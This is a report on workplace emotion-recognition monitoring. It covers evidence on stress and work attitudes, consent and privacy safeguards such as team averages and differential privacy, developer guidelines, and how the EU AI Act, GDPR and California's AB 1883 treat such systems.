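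The settings studied also differ from an office with a permanent emotion camera. Many of the field studies took place in call centres. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects on stress and satisfaction in real jobs, where people have more to lose and cannot leave after five minutes.

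Emotion monitoring could have larger effects than other monitoring, because Ravid and colleagues consider the tracking of thoughts, feelings and physiology the most invasive kind. Their stress results don't confirm this, since the effect did not differ significantly with what was monitored. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites a 2015 study by Jeske and Santuzzi that linked close monitoring to lower job satisfaction and commitment. The study covered cameras, but also data entry and recordings of chats and calls.

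### What makes monitoring better or worse?

The reason an employer gives for monitoring seems to affect how employees feel about it. Ravid and colleagues grouped measures such as satisfaction, fairness and commitment as work attitudes. A negative correlation between monitoring and these attitudes means that monitored workers had worse ones.

| Purpose given to workers | Correlation with attitudes | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
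|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | −0.20 | −0.38 to −0.03 | 9 |
| Safety or administration | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Training and development | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.61 | 3 |
| No stated purpose | −0.27 | −0.59 to 0.05 | 3 |

This pattern fits the interviews, in which people were more open to fatigue alarms than to performance scores. But the estimates for training and for no stated purpose are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. A company can't get the benefit by calling its system a well-being programme if managers use the scores to decide promotions.

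Monitoring wasn't clearly less stressful when it had a kinder purpose. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.15 when the purpose was judging performance, 0.16 when it was safety or administration, and 0.19 when workers got no explanation. Ravid and colleagues write that all three were statistically significant, but the interval they print for safety and administration, −0.04 to 0.37, includes zero. None of the studies of monitoring for training measured stress, so we can't tell from this analysis whether monitoring used for friendly coaching avoids adding stress.

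Monitoring is transparent when employers tell employees what they collect, when and why. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. However, telling employees exactly how emotion software scores a smile also shows them how to raise their scores.

Control can mean letting employees decide when monitoring happens or limiting who sees the results. *From Monitoring to Assisting* (Lopes, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that monitoring seems fairer when it provides constructive feedback and employees can help decide how to interpret the data. An employee who could turn off the camera would have real control over it, but she might turn it off on her worst days, and the remaining data would then make her look happier than she was.

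Siegel and colleagues found signs that both feedback and performance targets worsen monitoring's effects on employees. Privately telling an employee that she interrupted colleagues may help her, but frequent reminders that she is below target may only add pressure. Ethical Systems reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish people. It also reports worse effects when monitoring is unpredictable or continuous, as it is with an emotion camera that runs all day.

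Targets can work when the employer measures the outcome it wants. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target for it. The fuel was saved however the captains felt about the target, but employees could meet a target for smiling without giving the employer what it wants.

Monitoring also needs to lead to help. Lopes and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of technology for workplace stress and found a large gap between measuring stress and doing something about it. Of the 34 studies that monitored stress, 27 also required workers to fill in surveys. Those workers had the burden of both methods, often without getting practical help in return.

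### Does the camera change what it measures?

If monitoring makes employees tense or leads them to perform for the camera, the software no longer measures how they would feel and behave unmonitored. This circularity objection covers several problems, and better software would solve only some of them.

Monitoring can change the mood it is meant to measure. Suppose the camera makes an employee anxious when she would otherwise feel relaxed. Even if the software correctly detects her anxiety, her manager may blame her workload or her team instead of the camera.

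Monitoring can change an employee's expression without changing her mood. If she smiles for the camera, even a perfect smile detector would overestimate how happy she is.

An employee who distrusts the cameras may also become more guarded in the staff survey, and seem cheerful both on video and in her answers. The software would then appear more accurate because its scores agreed with the survey, although neither reflected how she felt.

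Defenders of cameras can reasonably argue that people get used to them and that surveys have similar problems, since a question about stress can make people think about stress, and employees may lie to protect themselves. A constant effect would also do little harm to some comparisons. If the camera lowered everyone's score by the same amount every day, the company could still see whether this month was better than last month.

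The effect of monitoring on employees' behaviour is unlikely to be constant. Someone worried about losing her job has more reason to smile than someone with a secure position, and both may try harder just before a performance review. If employees slowly relax after the cameras are installed, their scores may rise for months, and a manager could easily mistake this for the success of a new well-being programme.

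The evidence supports parts of the objection. The meta-analyses link monitoring to higher stress, and the interviewed workers described changing their expressions. Lopes and colleagues cite research suggesting that compulsory wearables can add to workers' stress when they feel their privacy is threatened. None of this research tests whether an emotion camera changes mood, expression and survey answers together. The student-team, diary and Chinese-office studies couldn't test it either, because they had no comparison group without cameras.

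A randomised trial could. The researchers would assign whole teams to different conditions, because people in one room share a camera and talk to each other. An outside organisation would collect short mood reports from everyone and keep individual answers from the employer. The results might look like these made-up scores out of 10:

| Condition | Mood in confidential reports | Mood according to the camera |
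|---|---|---|
| No camera | 7.0 | – |
| Camera scores go only to outside researchers | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Camera scores go only to the employee | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Camera scores go to managers | 6.6 | 6.6 |

In this example, giving managers access lowers reported mood by 0.3 points compared with giving access only to researchers, but it raises the camera's score by 0.6. The employer would see an improvement while employees felt worse. The two averages in the last row match exactly, so a vendor could present the least trustworthy condition as the most accurate.

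The first row has no camera score because filming people secretly would be unethical. The trial could therefore measure how cameras affect reported mood and how access to the scores affects expressions, but not how people's faces look when they are unaware of any camera. The mood reports should start several weeks before the cameras do and continue for months, so the researchers can see whether any reaction fades.

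A trial of how monitoring affects employees' mood would have to be fairly large. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the effect on job satisfaction was a correlation of about 0.10 in size, equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between equally sized groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 390 people in each condition if their moods were independent. If they worked in teams of ten whose members' moods were slightly similar (a correlation of 0.05 within teams), it would need about 570 people, or 57 teams, per condition. Measuring each person's mood beforehand would reduce these numbers.

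The results could also guide what a company does next. If mood fell only when managers saw the scores, the company could keep private feedback and end managers' access. If mood fell in every condition with a camera, the company would have to remove the cameras to undo the effect.

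## Can consent and privacy safeguards protect employees?

Consent and technical safeguards can protect employees to some extent, but most depend on the employer keeping its promises. A company that hides individual scores from managers, for example, may still hold months of video of its staff. Employees also have good reasons to consent to monitoring they don't want.

### What else does the camera record?

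A camera that runs all day to measure mood can also record other things, such as an employee taking a tablet every morning, no longer talking to a colleague she used to have lunch with, or leaving her desk more often than before. It also films cleaners, visitors and, in a home office, family members, none of whom agreed to take part. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) counts monitoring outside normal working hours as a separate privacy harm. A webcam at home could easily keep running after the employee finishes work.

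The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2021) notes that software can use biometric data to infer workers' moods, concentration, health or personality, which affects their privacy even if nobody is trying to identify them. The risk grows as readings accumulate, because a history of someone's emotional states may reveal conditions such as depression, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021).

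An inference about an employee's feelings can do harm whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the software labels an employee as sad for three weeks. If she was only concentrating, her manager may wrongly decide that she can't cope with an important client. If she was sad because of a miscarriage, he has learned about a grief she chose not to show at work and, not knowing the cause, may conclude that she dislikes her job. As EDPS points out, the software cannot explain what triggered an emotion, yet organisations usually treat its results as facts. Better accuracy would reduce the harm from false readings but expose more of what people want to keep private.

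If a dashboard shows anger but the employee says she was concentrating, keeping the data secure doesn't settle which interpretation should prevail. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that earlier work on ethics and privacy covers who protects emotion data and where companies may use it, but doesn't directly address who has the final say over what an emotion means.

### Why does the software need to tell people apart?

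A single reading of "sad" is of little use to an employer. To compare an employee's expression with her usual one or detect a change over a month, the software must recognise her from one video to the next. It can do this with a stored template of her face, as in the student-team study.

A company can replace an employee's name with a code (a pseudonym) such as "Employee 17", so that someone who glances at the scores can't see whose they are. But anyone who has a staff photograph and the template that links the employee's face to the code can work out who Employee 17 is. The employee's desk or working hours may also be enough to identify them.

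In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used public voting records to identify people in hospital records that contained no names. She matched the two sets of records by birth date, sex and postcode, a combination that was unique for many patients, as Nissim, Steinke and colleagues explain in *Differential Privacy* (2018). An employer has many more records to match, including rotas, holiday requests and door-card records.

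A company could give each employee a new code every morning and delete the biometric templates every night. This would make it hard to follow one person through the month, but the software would also lose its baseline for that person's normal behaviour.

Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, note that expression software and identification software often use the same mapped points on the face. They studied 86 US patent applications that mentioned recognising the emotions of workers or job candidates, and many also claimed to recognise identity.

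### Can an employee freely say no?

Consent is meant to let each employee decide whether the benefits are worth the risks. But employees depend on their employer for income and, in the United States, often for health insurance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes workers as particularly vulnerable in its explanation of the EU's ban on most emotion recognition at work.

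Refusing may also make an employee stand out, especially if most of her colleagues agree. If nine people in a team of ten join a voluntary programme, the tenth may be the only one without a score. Her manager then knows that she refused and may wonder what she is hiding.

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) explored this problem through six online focus groups with 15 people from the US, the UK, Canada and India, including software developers, designers, researchers and a union organiser. The groups lasted about 90 minutes each, and one ended up with a single participant. The team asked people to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, a made-up app that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and gives users insights into their well-being. Using it was optional, but managers encouraged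 it.

The discussions used FRIES, a test that the sexual-health organisation Planned Parenthood uses to explain sexual consent. The letters stand for the five criteria in the table.

| Criterion | Problems that participants raised |
|---|---|
| Freely given | People may agree because they fear disappointing a manager or losing their job. |
| Reversible | Few services offer an easy way to review or withdraw consent later. |
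| Informed | Workers may not know how the software uses their data or what rights they have. Some wrongly think that HIPAA, a US health-privacy law, protects them from their employer. |
| Enthusiastic | People often give up data in exchange for a useful service without being enthusiastic about it. |
| Specific | The original form required people to share all the data or none. |

Chowdhary and colleagues then showed participants three possible improvements. One was a clearer consent screen with separate choices for each kind of data. Participants generally liked it, but those who built AI systems doubted that the software could work properly if people withheld some data.

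Another option was a meeting with a manager and one of the app's developers. The union organiser said this would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns". An autistic participant was worried about the app but would not tell a manager, because doing so could reveal their autism.

The last was a government policy on employees' health data. Some participants thought it would work because employers don't like being sued, while others doubted that companies would comply.

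Participants also wanted a guarantee that nobody would suffer for refusing, and one said that managers should not know who had signed up. Keeping this from managers would be difficult. The union organiser pointed out that an employer might be able to see from her work computer whether she had opened the app, even if the app encrypted all its data.

Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that the lack of meaningful consent is a structural problem that better consent forms alone cannot solve. Their study is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often people agree under pressure, because the app was imaginary and the group was small. The participants were also highly educated, and most worked in technology. A warehouse worker on a temporary contract would probably find it harder to refuse than they would.

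### The case for letting employees choose

Some participants were less worried. One thought singling out an individual would be coercive but offering the app to everybody would be fine. Another, who had run a charity, could imagine using it under an employer who cared about workers' interests.

These views support a reasonable argument for letting employees take part if they are informed and can withdraw. People accept many risks at work because they need the money, and we don't usually treat their agreement as meaningless. If an employee wants software to warn her that her depression may be returning, a ban takes away her choice in order to protect colleagues who might feel pressured. The employer could instead explain the system honestly and let people stop at any time. Yu and colleagues built a control into their application that turns off the camera and eye tracker, and they argue that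 this makes consent an ongoing choice.

The case for relying on consent is strongest if the employer can't tell who takes part. One participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' study suggested that companies give everyone $500 for health technology or a gym membership without asking how they spend it. The case is weaker for a camera in a shared office, because an employee can't consent for a colleague whom the camera also records. Letting employees pause the recording may not help much if their manager can see when they do it.

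### What do the safeguards prevent?

If video is processed on each employee's computer, the company doesn't have to collect everyone's footage in one place. Yu and colleagues' model, which analyses computer activity, runs on the user's device, but the researchers had to collect workers' records to train it. An employer that controls the laptops could also install an update that sends the results to its own servers.

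Deleting the video soon after analysis prevents managers from watching it and the company from running new software on it later. This limits function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for. It works only if the company deletes every copy, including backups. Deletion also has a drawback for employees, because someone whom the software labelled as angry can no longer use the video to show that she was squinting at her screen.

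If the company stores only scores, nobody can look through old images of employees. But timestamped scores still show when someone was away from her desk. If an employee has no readings for twenty minutes at the same times each day, a manager might guess that she is praying or expressing breast milk. Over time, the scores can also form an emotional history that might reveal depression.

If only the employee can see her scores, her manager cannot routinely check them. However, he could ask to see them at her annual review, and refusing might look bad. Boyd and Andalibi describe similar function creep, in which managers require workers to use a product designed for personal use and hand over the data. The company could forbid managers to ask, and the software could delete scores after a few days so there is less to show.

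A ban on using scores in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal addresses one of employees' main fears, but it is hard to enforce if managers can see the scores. A manager who has read that someone is "disengaged" can give another reason for not promoting her. Some developers have such decisions in mind. One patent in Boyd and Andalibi's study lists "laying-off underperforming employees" as a possible use of the results. Many of the patent applications were written as if the software's estimates were true and employers would act on them, in some cases by hiring or firing people. These are proposals rather than evidence of use, but they show why employees need more than an employer's promise that the monitoring is for their well-being.

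Independent oversight can make such promises more credible. An outside auditor could check who had opened the data and whether the company had deleted the video on time. One participant in the consent study cited European workers' councils as a barrier to data misuse. But an overseer needs technical knowledge, access to the system and the power to impose penalties. The union organiser in the same study complained that the US labour board is slow and that companies have little to lose when they break the rules.

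### Can a team average reveal one person's score?

Many employers would prefer to show managers only team averages. This protects individuals only if managers cannot infer individual results from the averages, and Lopes and colleagues warn that careful analysis can still identify people in aggregated data.

Suppose a team of five has an average score of 3.4 on Monday, on a scale of 1 to 5. On Tuesday, Ben is absent and the other four average 3.75. If their scores have not changed, the manager can work out Ben's score:

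- Monday's total: 5 × 3.4 = 17
- Tuesday's total: 4 × 3.75 = 15
- Ben's score on Monday: 17 − 15 = 2

If the other four had each scored 0.1 higher on Tuesday, the same calculation would give 1.6, which would still suggest that Ben was unhappy. Rounding the averages to one decimal place doesn't help if the scores are whole numbers, because 15 is the only total for four people whose average rounds to 3.8.

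Privacy researchers call this a differencing attack, even if the manager means no harm and only notices that the average rises whenever Ben is away.

A company can publish averages only for groups of at least five, so that a manager can't work out one person's score by comparing the averages of smaller groups. But this rule fails when two large groups differ by one person. A manager who can see averages for a department of 20 and for its 19 full-time members can calculate the only part-timer's score. The company must therefore check the differences between groups as well as their sizes. Neither check helps if a team's average is the highest or lowest possible score, because every member must then have that score.

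Larger minimum group sizes protect people better but can hide problems. If the scores of six people in a department of 30 fall from 4 to 2, the department's average falls by only 0.4 and doesn't show which team needs help.

### How much noise would hide Ben's score?

Another defence is to add a random number, or noise, to each average before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how well such a method protects people. According to Nissim and colleagues, it guarantees that anyone who sees the result will draw essentially the same conclusion about a person's private information whether or not the calculation used that information.

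A number called epsilon (ε) sets how strict the guarantee is. Changing Ben's score can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 2.7 times when ε is 1. At that setting, a manager who thought there was a 50% chance that Ben was unhappy could be at most 73% sure after seeing the average.

On a scale of 1 to 5, one person's score can change the average by at most 4 divided by the number of people. A standard method adds noise whose average size is that maximum divided by ε, which is 0.8 points for a team of five and an ε of 1. If the company added this noise on both days, the manager's estimate of Ben's score would be wrong by about 6 points on average, more than the whole scale. But the noise could also easily make the team's real average of 3.4 appear as 2.6 or 4.2.

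The possible loss of privacy also grows with each result the company publishes. To keep the total ε at 1 over 20 working days, the company would have to use an ε of 0.05 each day, which requires 20 times as much noise. The table shows the average error for groups of different sizes.

| People in the group | One average a month | One average every working day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
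| 100 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

A company of 200 could publish a useful monthly average, but a daily score for a team of five would be meaningless. A weaker privacy guarantee would need less noise, but choosing ε, which sets the strength of the guarantee, is a matter of judgement. *Understanding ε for Differential Privacy in Differencing Attack Scenarios* analyses how different values affect attacks on counts, sums and averages. Gary Howarth, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, says there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness.

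Adding noise to the published average doesn't protect the individual scores behind it. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warn that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data, so a hacker or a curious administrator could still look up Ben's score. Each employee's device could instead add noise before sending her score, so the company never receives the true one. This would make the results less accurate. For the monthly average of 200 people, the average error would rise from 0.02 to about 0.3.

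Nor do these methods protect a team as a whole. If its average is low, a manager may hold that against everyone in it.

### Guidelines for developers

*Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes 12 guidelines under four headings. Seven of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft, which announced eight months later that it was withdrawing emotion inference from its Face service.

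| Heading | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Communication | Don't treat predictions as the truth about someone's feelings. Describe the system in specific language. Explain its purpose and limits. |
| Consent | Let users and bystanders opt in before any measurement. Make sure they understand what happens to their data. Let them decline without losing important opportunities. |
| Calibration | Train the model on people like those it will measure. Allow for differences between individuals and groups. Let users give feedback to improve it. |
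| Contingency | Let users review and delete measurements that identify them. Let them give feedback anonymously, and make clear who is accountable. Detect conditions that differ from the training data. |

Several of these requirements would be hard to meet with an office camera. A ceiling camera films visitors before they can opt in, and feedback is hardly anonymous in a team of three. The hardest requirement to meet is the freedom to decline. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot easily guarantee equal power in some existing uses, such as selecting job candidates.

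They recommend keeping emotion data private by default, for the user's reflection. If sharing it would clearly benefit the user, they suggest sharing only aggregated data or data with added noise. They also suggest that software report what is visible, such as "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness". A fatigue alarm that only the driver hears could follow most of this advice, but a mood score on a manager's dashboard would conflict with much of it.

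The guidelines are voluntary, and Boyd and Andalibi found that the workplace patent applications often conflicted with existing ethical guidelines. A buyer could still ask a vendor to show how its product meets each guideline. Hernandez and colleagues also advise developers to consider whether emotion recognition is the right tool.

### Would an anonymous survey be less intrusive?

The EDPS similarly recommends asking whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. If the aim is to learn how staff are doing, the obvious alternative is a voluntary, anonymous survey.

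A camera that records one image a second collects 28,800 images in an eight-hour day, and the employee has little control over what they show. It can also film her colleagues or her children. A survey like the one in the student workshop collects 16 answers, and she decides what to put in each. If the survey is truly anonymous, nobody knows whether she answered.

A camera might show that a team looks unhappy, but employees can say, if asked, whether the cause is the workload, the manager or broken heating.

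Surveys have privacy problems too. A personal link can record who answered, and the subtraction that revealed Ben's score also works on survey averages, so employers need minimum group sizes or added noise here as well. An anonymous survey also can't warn an employee that she seems close to burnout.

Low response rates are another weakness of surveys. Kawakami and colleagues cite an estimated rate of only 9% in the US, but that figure comes from telephone polls of the public and is a poor guide to staff surveys. Even so, some employees will always ignore staff surveys, and if the unhappiest people don't answer, the results will look too good.

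If employees can freely refuse to be filmed, the unhappiest may be the ones who refuse, and the company's data will then leave them out, just as a survey does when they don't respond. Filming everyone avoids this gap, but only by taking away the choice to refuse.

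## What does the law allow?

In the European Union, employers may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from video, except for medical or safety reasons. A similar ban takes effect in California on 1 January 2027. Neither ban has an exception for employees who consent. The United Kingdom, Illinois and China have no equivalent ban, but they restrict how employers collect and use data about faces. In all these places, employers can still film staff for ordinary purposes such as preventing theft, within the limits of privacy law.

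### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, has applied since 2 February 2025. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, guidance from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, divides the ban into three conditions: someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it; the system infers emotions from biometric data, such as facial images or a voice; and this happens at a workplace or an educational institution. A vendor can therefore break the law by selling such a system, and an employer by using it.

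The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. It interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and hiring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Software that reads job candidates' expressions in a video interview would therefore fall under the ban. A shop may still analyse its customers' emotions but must make sure the system doesn't track nearby staff.

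The Act sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000.

The Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act are not binding, unlike the Act itself, as a Commission official told reporters (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*). Regulators will probably follow the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

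### When does a smile become an emotion?

Under the guidelines, software infers an emotion if it concludes from a smile that someone is happy, but not if it only detects the smile. In a one-page summary, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen likewise tells employers that they may record movements and facial expressions but may not infer feelings from them.

Most expression software counts as inferring emotions under the Act, because it produces labels such as "happy". Renaming the label "smiling" wouldn't help an employer who used the smiles to judge morale, because the Act's preamble excludes visible expressions only if nobody uses them to identify or infer emotions. The Commission also treats "attitude" as equivalent to emotion, to stop companies from avoiding the ban by changing their wording.

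The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so a camera that detects a pilot's drooping eyelids to prevent an accident falls outside the ban and doesn't need the safety exception. Stress is harder to classify because it is partly physical and partly a feeling. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act doesn't separate mood from emotion. The preamble's list of emotions doesn't mention lasting moods, but it is not exhaustive and includes satisfaction and amusement, so a company seems to have a weak argument if it claims that its software is exempt because it measures a lasting mood.

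The ban does not cover software that infers feelings from what employees write, because the content of a message is not biometric data. An employer could therefore use AI to search staff emails for signs of unhappiness without breaking this article, although data protection law might still prohibit it.

The meaning of "biometric data" is uncertain. The AI Act defines it as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, without the requirement in EU data protection law that the data can identify someone. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition to the ban, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be read in the light of data protection law. If a court adopted the narrower definition, a camera system that counted frowns but couldn't identify anyone might fall outside the ban.

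Another gap is that the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Predicting from an employee's face that she is about to resign, as Sun tried to do with the Chinese office data, might therefore be legal if the software didn't also infer her emotions. The Dutch data protection authority, however, thinks the ban covers intentions too. Sun's models would probably have been banned in any case, because they used emotion probabilities to make the prediction.

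It is also unclear whether the ban covers a product with another main purpose, such as a meeting-transcription tool that can also infer emotions. An employer who never uses the emotion feature has a good defence, but one who opens the emotion report after each meeting would find it much harder to argue that the tool was only for transcription.

### Medical and safety reasons

An employer can't avoid the ban by calling mood monitoring a health programme. The Commission interprets the medical exception as covering only purposes such as therapy, using products approved as medical devices, and not general monitoring of stress or burnout. This interpretation fits the Act's preamble, which allows such systems "strictly" for medical or safety reasons.

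The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud, so a bank couldn't use it to look for nervous cashiers. The employer must have an explicit need, limit how long the system runs and whom it covers, and not reuse the data for anything else. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen cites better access for disabled people as an example of a permitted purpose. An app that describes colleagues' expressions to a blind employee could therefore be legal, even if it names their emotions.

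The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an employee's own training, as long as the results never reach the personnel department and can't affect her assessment or promotion. This would allow the kind of private feedback that several technology workers in the diary study wanted. But the Act has no exception for training, so an employer who relies on this part of the guidelines takes a legal risk.

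Emotion recognition that falls under an exception is still "high-risk" under the Act, so it carries duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. In June 2026 the European Parliament postponed when important parts of the Act take effect, according to Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026). The ban on emotion recognition had already applied for more than a year by then.

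### Can researchers still film employees?

The EU's data protection authorities wanted the ban to include exceptions for health and research. Article 5(1)(f) allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, but another article exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university team could therefore probably repeat the student-team study, if nobody used the scores to manage or grade the students. Without the research exemption, the ban would apply, because it covers educational institutions as well as workplaces.

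The Chinese office project would have more trouble under EU law. The company could also use the data for internal management, so research was not the system's sole purpose, and adding a researcher later would not have changed that.

The Act gives vendors less freedom than universities. It generally exempts product testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A start-up that tries out its emotion-recognition camera on a customer's staff probably can't defend the trial as product research.

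### The first Danish inspections

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen enforces the emotion ban and four of the Act's other bans in Denmark (*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*). In September 2026, it announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*).

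Call centres already use programs that analyse how staff sound, so telemarketing is a sensible place to look for emotion software. But the agency also enforces bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, which are at least as relevant to telephone sales. The inspections are evidence that a regulator has begun to check for banned AI, but not that any regulator has acted against a company for reading employees' faces.

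### What does data protection law add?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to workplace video in the EU whenever people in it are identifiable, whether or not AI analyses it. An employer needs a legal basis for filming, and consent is usually a poor one because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

Most employers therefore rely on "legitimate interests". They must have a genuine interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and show that employees' interests don't outweigh it. A shop that keeps losing cash can make a reasonable case for a camera over the till. A company that wants to know how its staff feel also has a genuine interest, but it would struggle to show that it needs a camera, because an anonymous survey would usually give a better answer with less intrusion.

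If the shop later added software to read employees' expressions in footage from the camera over the till, it would need a separate justification for that new use.

The best precedent on monitoring emotions involves voice recordings rather than video. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse recorded calls and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority required a separate assessment of employees' interests because of their subordinate position. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority did not classify the voice data as biometric. An employer can therefore lose a case under ordinary data protection rules even if its emotion data doesn't count as sensitive.

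Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A stored face template used to tell Ana from Ben is biometric data of this kind. An emotion score on its own might not be sensitive, but months of "sad" readings could count as health data if the employer used them to look for depression. To process sensitive data, the employer needs a justification beyond legitimate interests, such as explicit consent or a specific rule of employment law. Consent is again a problem here because employees may be afraid to refuse.

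The employer must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the system, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to employees and set out how the employer will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator. Continuous scoring of employees' faces would almost certainly need such an assessment, because it systematically monitors people who are in a weak position to object.

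Employees can also claim compensation. The law journal Lov&Data (2026) reports a case about a spreadsheet with details of people's social benefits, in which the Danish Supreme Court accepted that non-material damage can include negative feelings caused by an unauthorised disclosure. The claimant must prove both the breach and the harm it caused. An employee whose "anger" scores leaked to her colleagues could try to use this reasoning.

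The Danish data protection authority planned to focus in 2026 on technology that monitors employees, including CCTV and AI, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The Danish Data Protection Agency Steps Up Supervision of Employee Monitoring*. A Danish employer that uses cameras to monitor employees' emotions could therefore face two regulators, one for AI and one for data protection.

### California's ban from 2027

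California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state. It also bars them from using such tools to collect "neural data", meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law applies to companies, state and local government, public universities and labour contractors.

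This ban is in one way broader than the European one, because it doesn't depend on biometric data. A surveillance tool is any system that collects data about employees by means other than a person watching them, and the definition mentions communications. AI that infers employees' moods from their chat messages would therefore seem to be illegal in California but outside the EU's emotion ban. AI that looks for unhappiness in written staff survey comments might also be illegal, though legislators probably didn't have this in mind.

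The Californian ban is narrower in other ways. It protects employees, so it doesn't seem to cover job candidates or independent contractors. It also doesn't define "emotional state", so courts will have to decide whether the term includes stress, burnout or a general well-being score.

The law exempts work on aircraft and in defence, space and national security, but only where an employer reasonably needs the surveillance tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract. A defence company therefore can't rely on the exemption to monitor the mood of its sales team.

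The safety clause is harder to interpret. It allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could argue that this permits any safety tool, even one that infers emotions. An employee could answer that the words "or otherwise" show that safety tools must also comply with the ban. The bill's history supports the employer's reading, because the legislature deleted a condition in the April version that explicitly barred safety tools from using AI to infer emotions.

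The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. They can ask a court to stop the monitoring, and can seek punitive damages and legal costs. An employer may also have to pay a penalty of up to $500 for each violation.

The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a company scores 200 employees on each of 20 working days. If the whole programme is one violation, the maximum penalty is $500. If each employee counts separately, it is $100,000, and if each employee counts again every day, it is $2 million. The first version of the bill set the penalty "per employee", but legislators removed those words in April. A company could cite the deletion as evidence for the lowest figure, but it isn't conclusive.

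### How did the bill become so narrow?

The version of 13 April was much broader. It restricted surveillance tools whether or not they used AI, and it let workers sue. The legislature amended the bill four more times before passing it.

| Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Bans inferring emotions, protected characteristics such as religion, or protected activity such as organising a union; bans analysing people by their walk and collecting neural data; allows face recognition only for unlocking devices and secure areas |
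| 18 May | Limits the face-recognition ban to inferences used to dismiss or discipline workers; adds the exemption for aircraft and defence |
| 2 July | Keeps only the bans on emotions and neural data, and only for AI tools "capable of" these uses; deletes the condition on safety tools |
| 13 August | Removes independent contractors and workers' right to sue |
| 21 August | Bans using a tool for these purposes, instead of any tool capable of them; makes enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional |

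The last change helps employers whose video software has an emotion feature that they never use. Under the July version, merely using such software on staff could have been illegal. The change also makes violations harder to prove, because an investigator has to find out what the employer did with the software rather than what the software can do.

Employees may still have a way to sue. The legislature deleted the clause that allowed workers to bring their own cases, but the enacted law still lists an employee among those who "may recover a penalty". Another Californian law, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets employees sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, and their lawyers may try to use it here.

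*AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's April version, covers the arguments on both sides. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that AI surveillance differs from an ordinary camera because it draws conclusions about workers, often unreliably and with bias against some groups. One of its examples was call-centre software at MetLife and Humana that monitored whether staff sounded happy and told supervisors who had needed the most prompts. The federation also worried about the effect on unions, citing a company that claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" from employee surveys and other data.

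California's existing privacy law gives workers at larger companies the right to see their data and limit some uses of it, but Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, pointed out that it doesn't cover public employers or small firms. The group also argued that employers could achieve every legitimate aim just as well without biometric tools. This argument is convincing for monitoring mood, but less so for detecting when a lorry driver is falling asleep.

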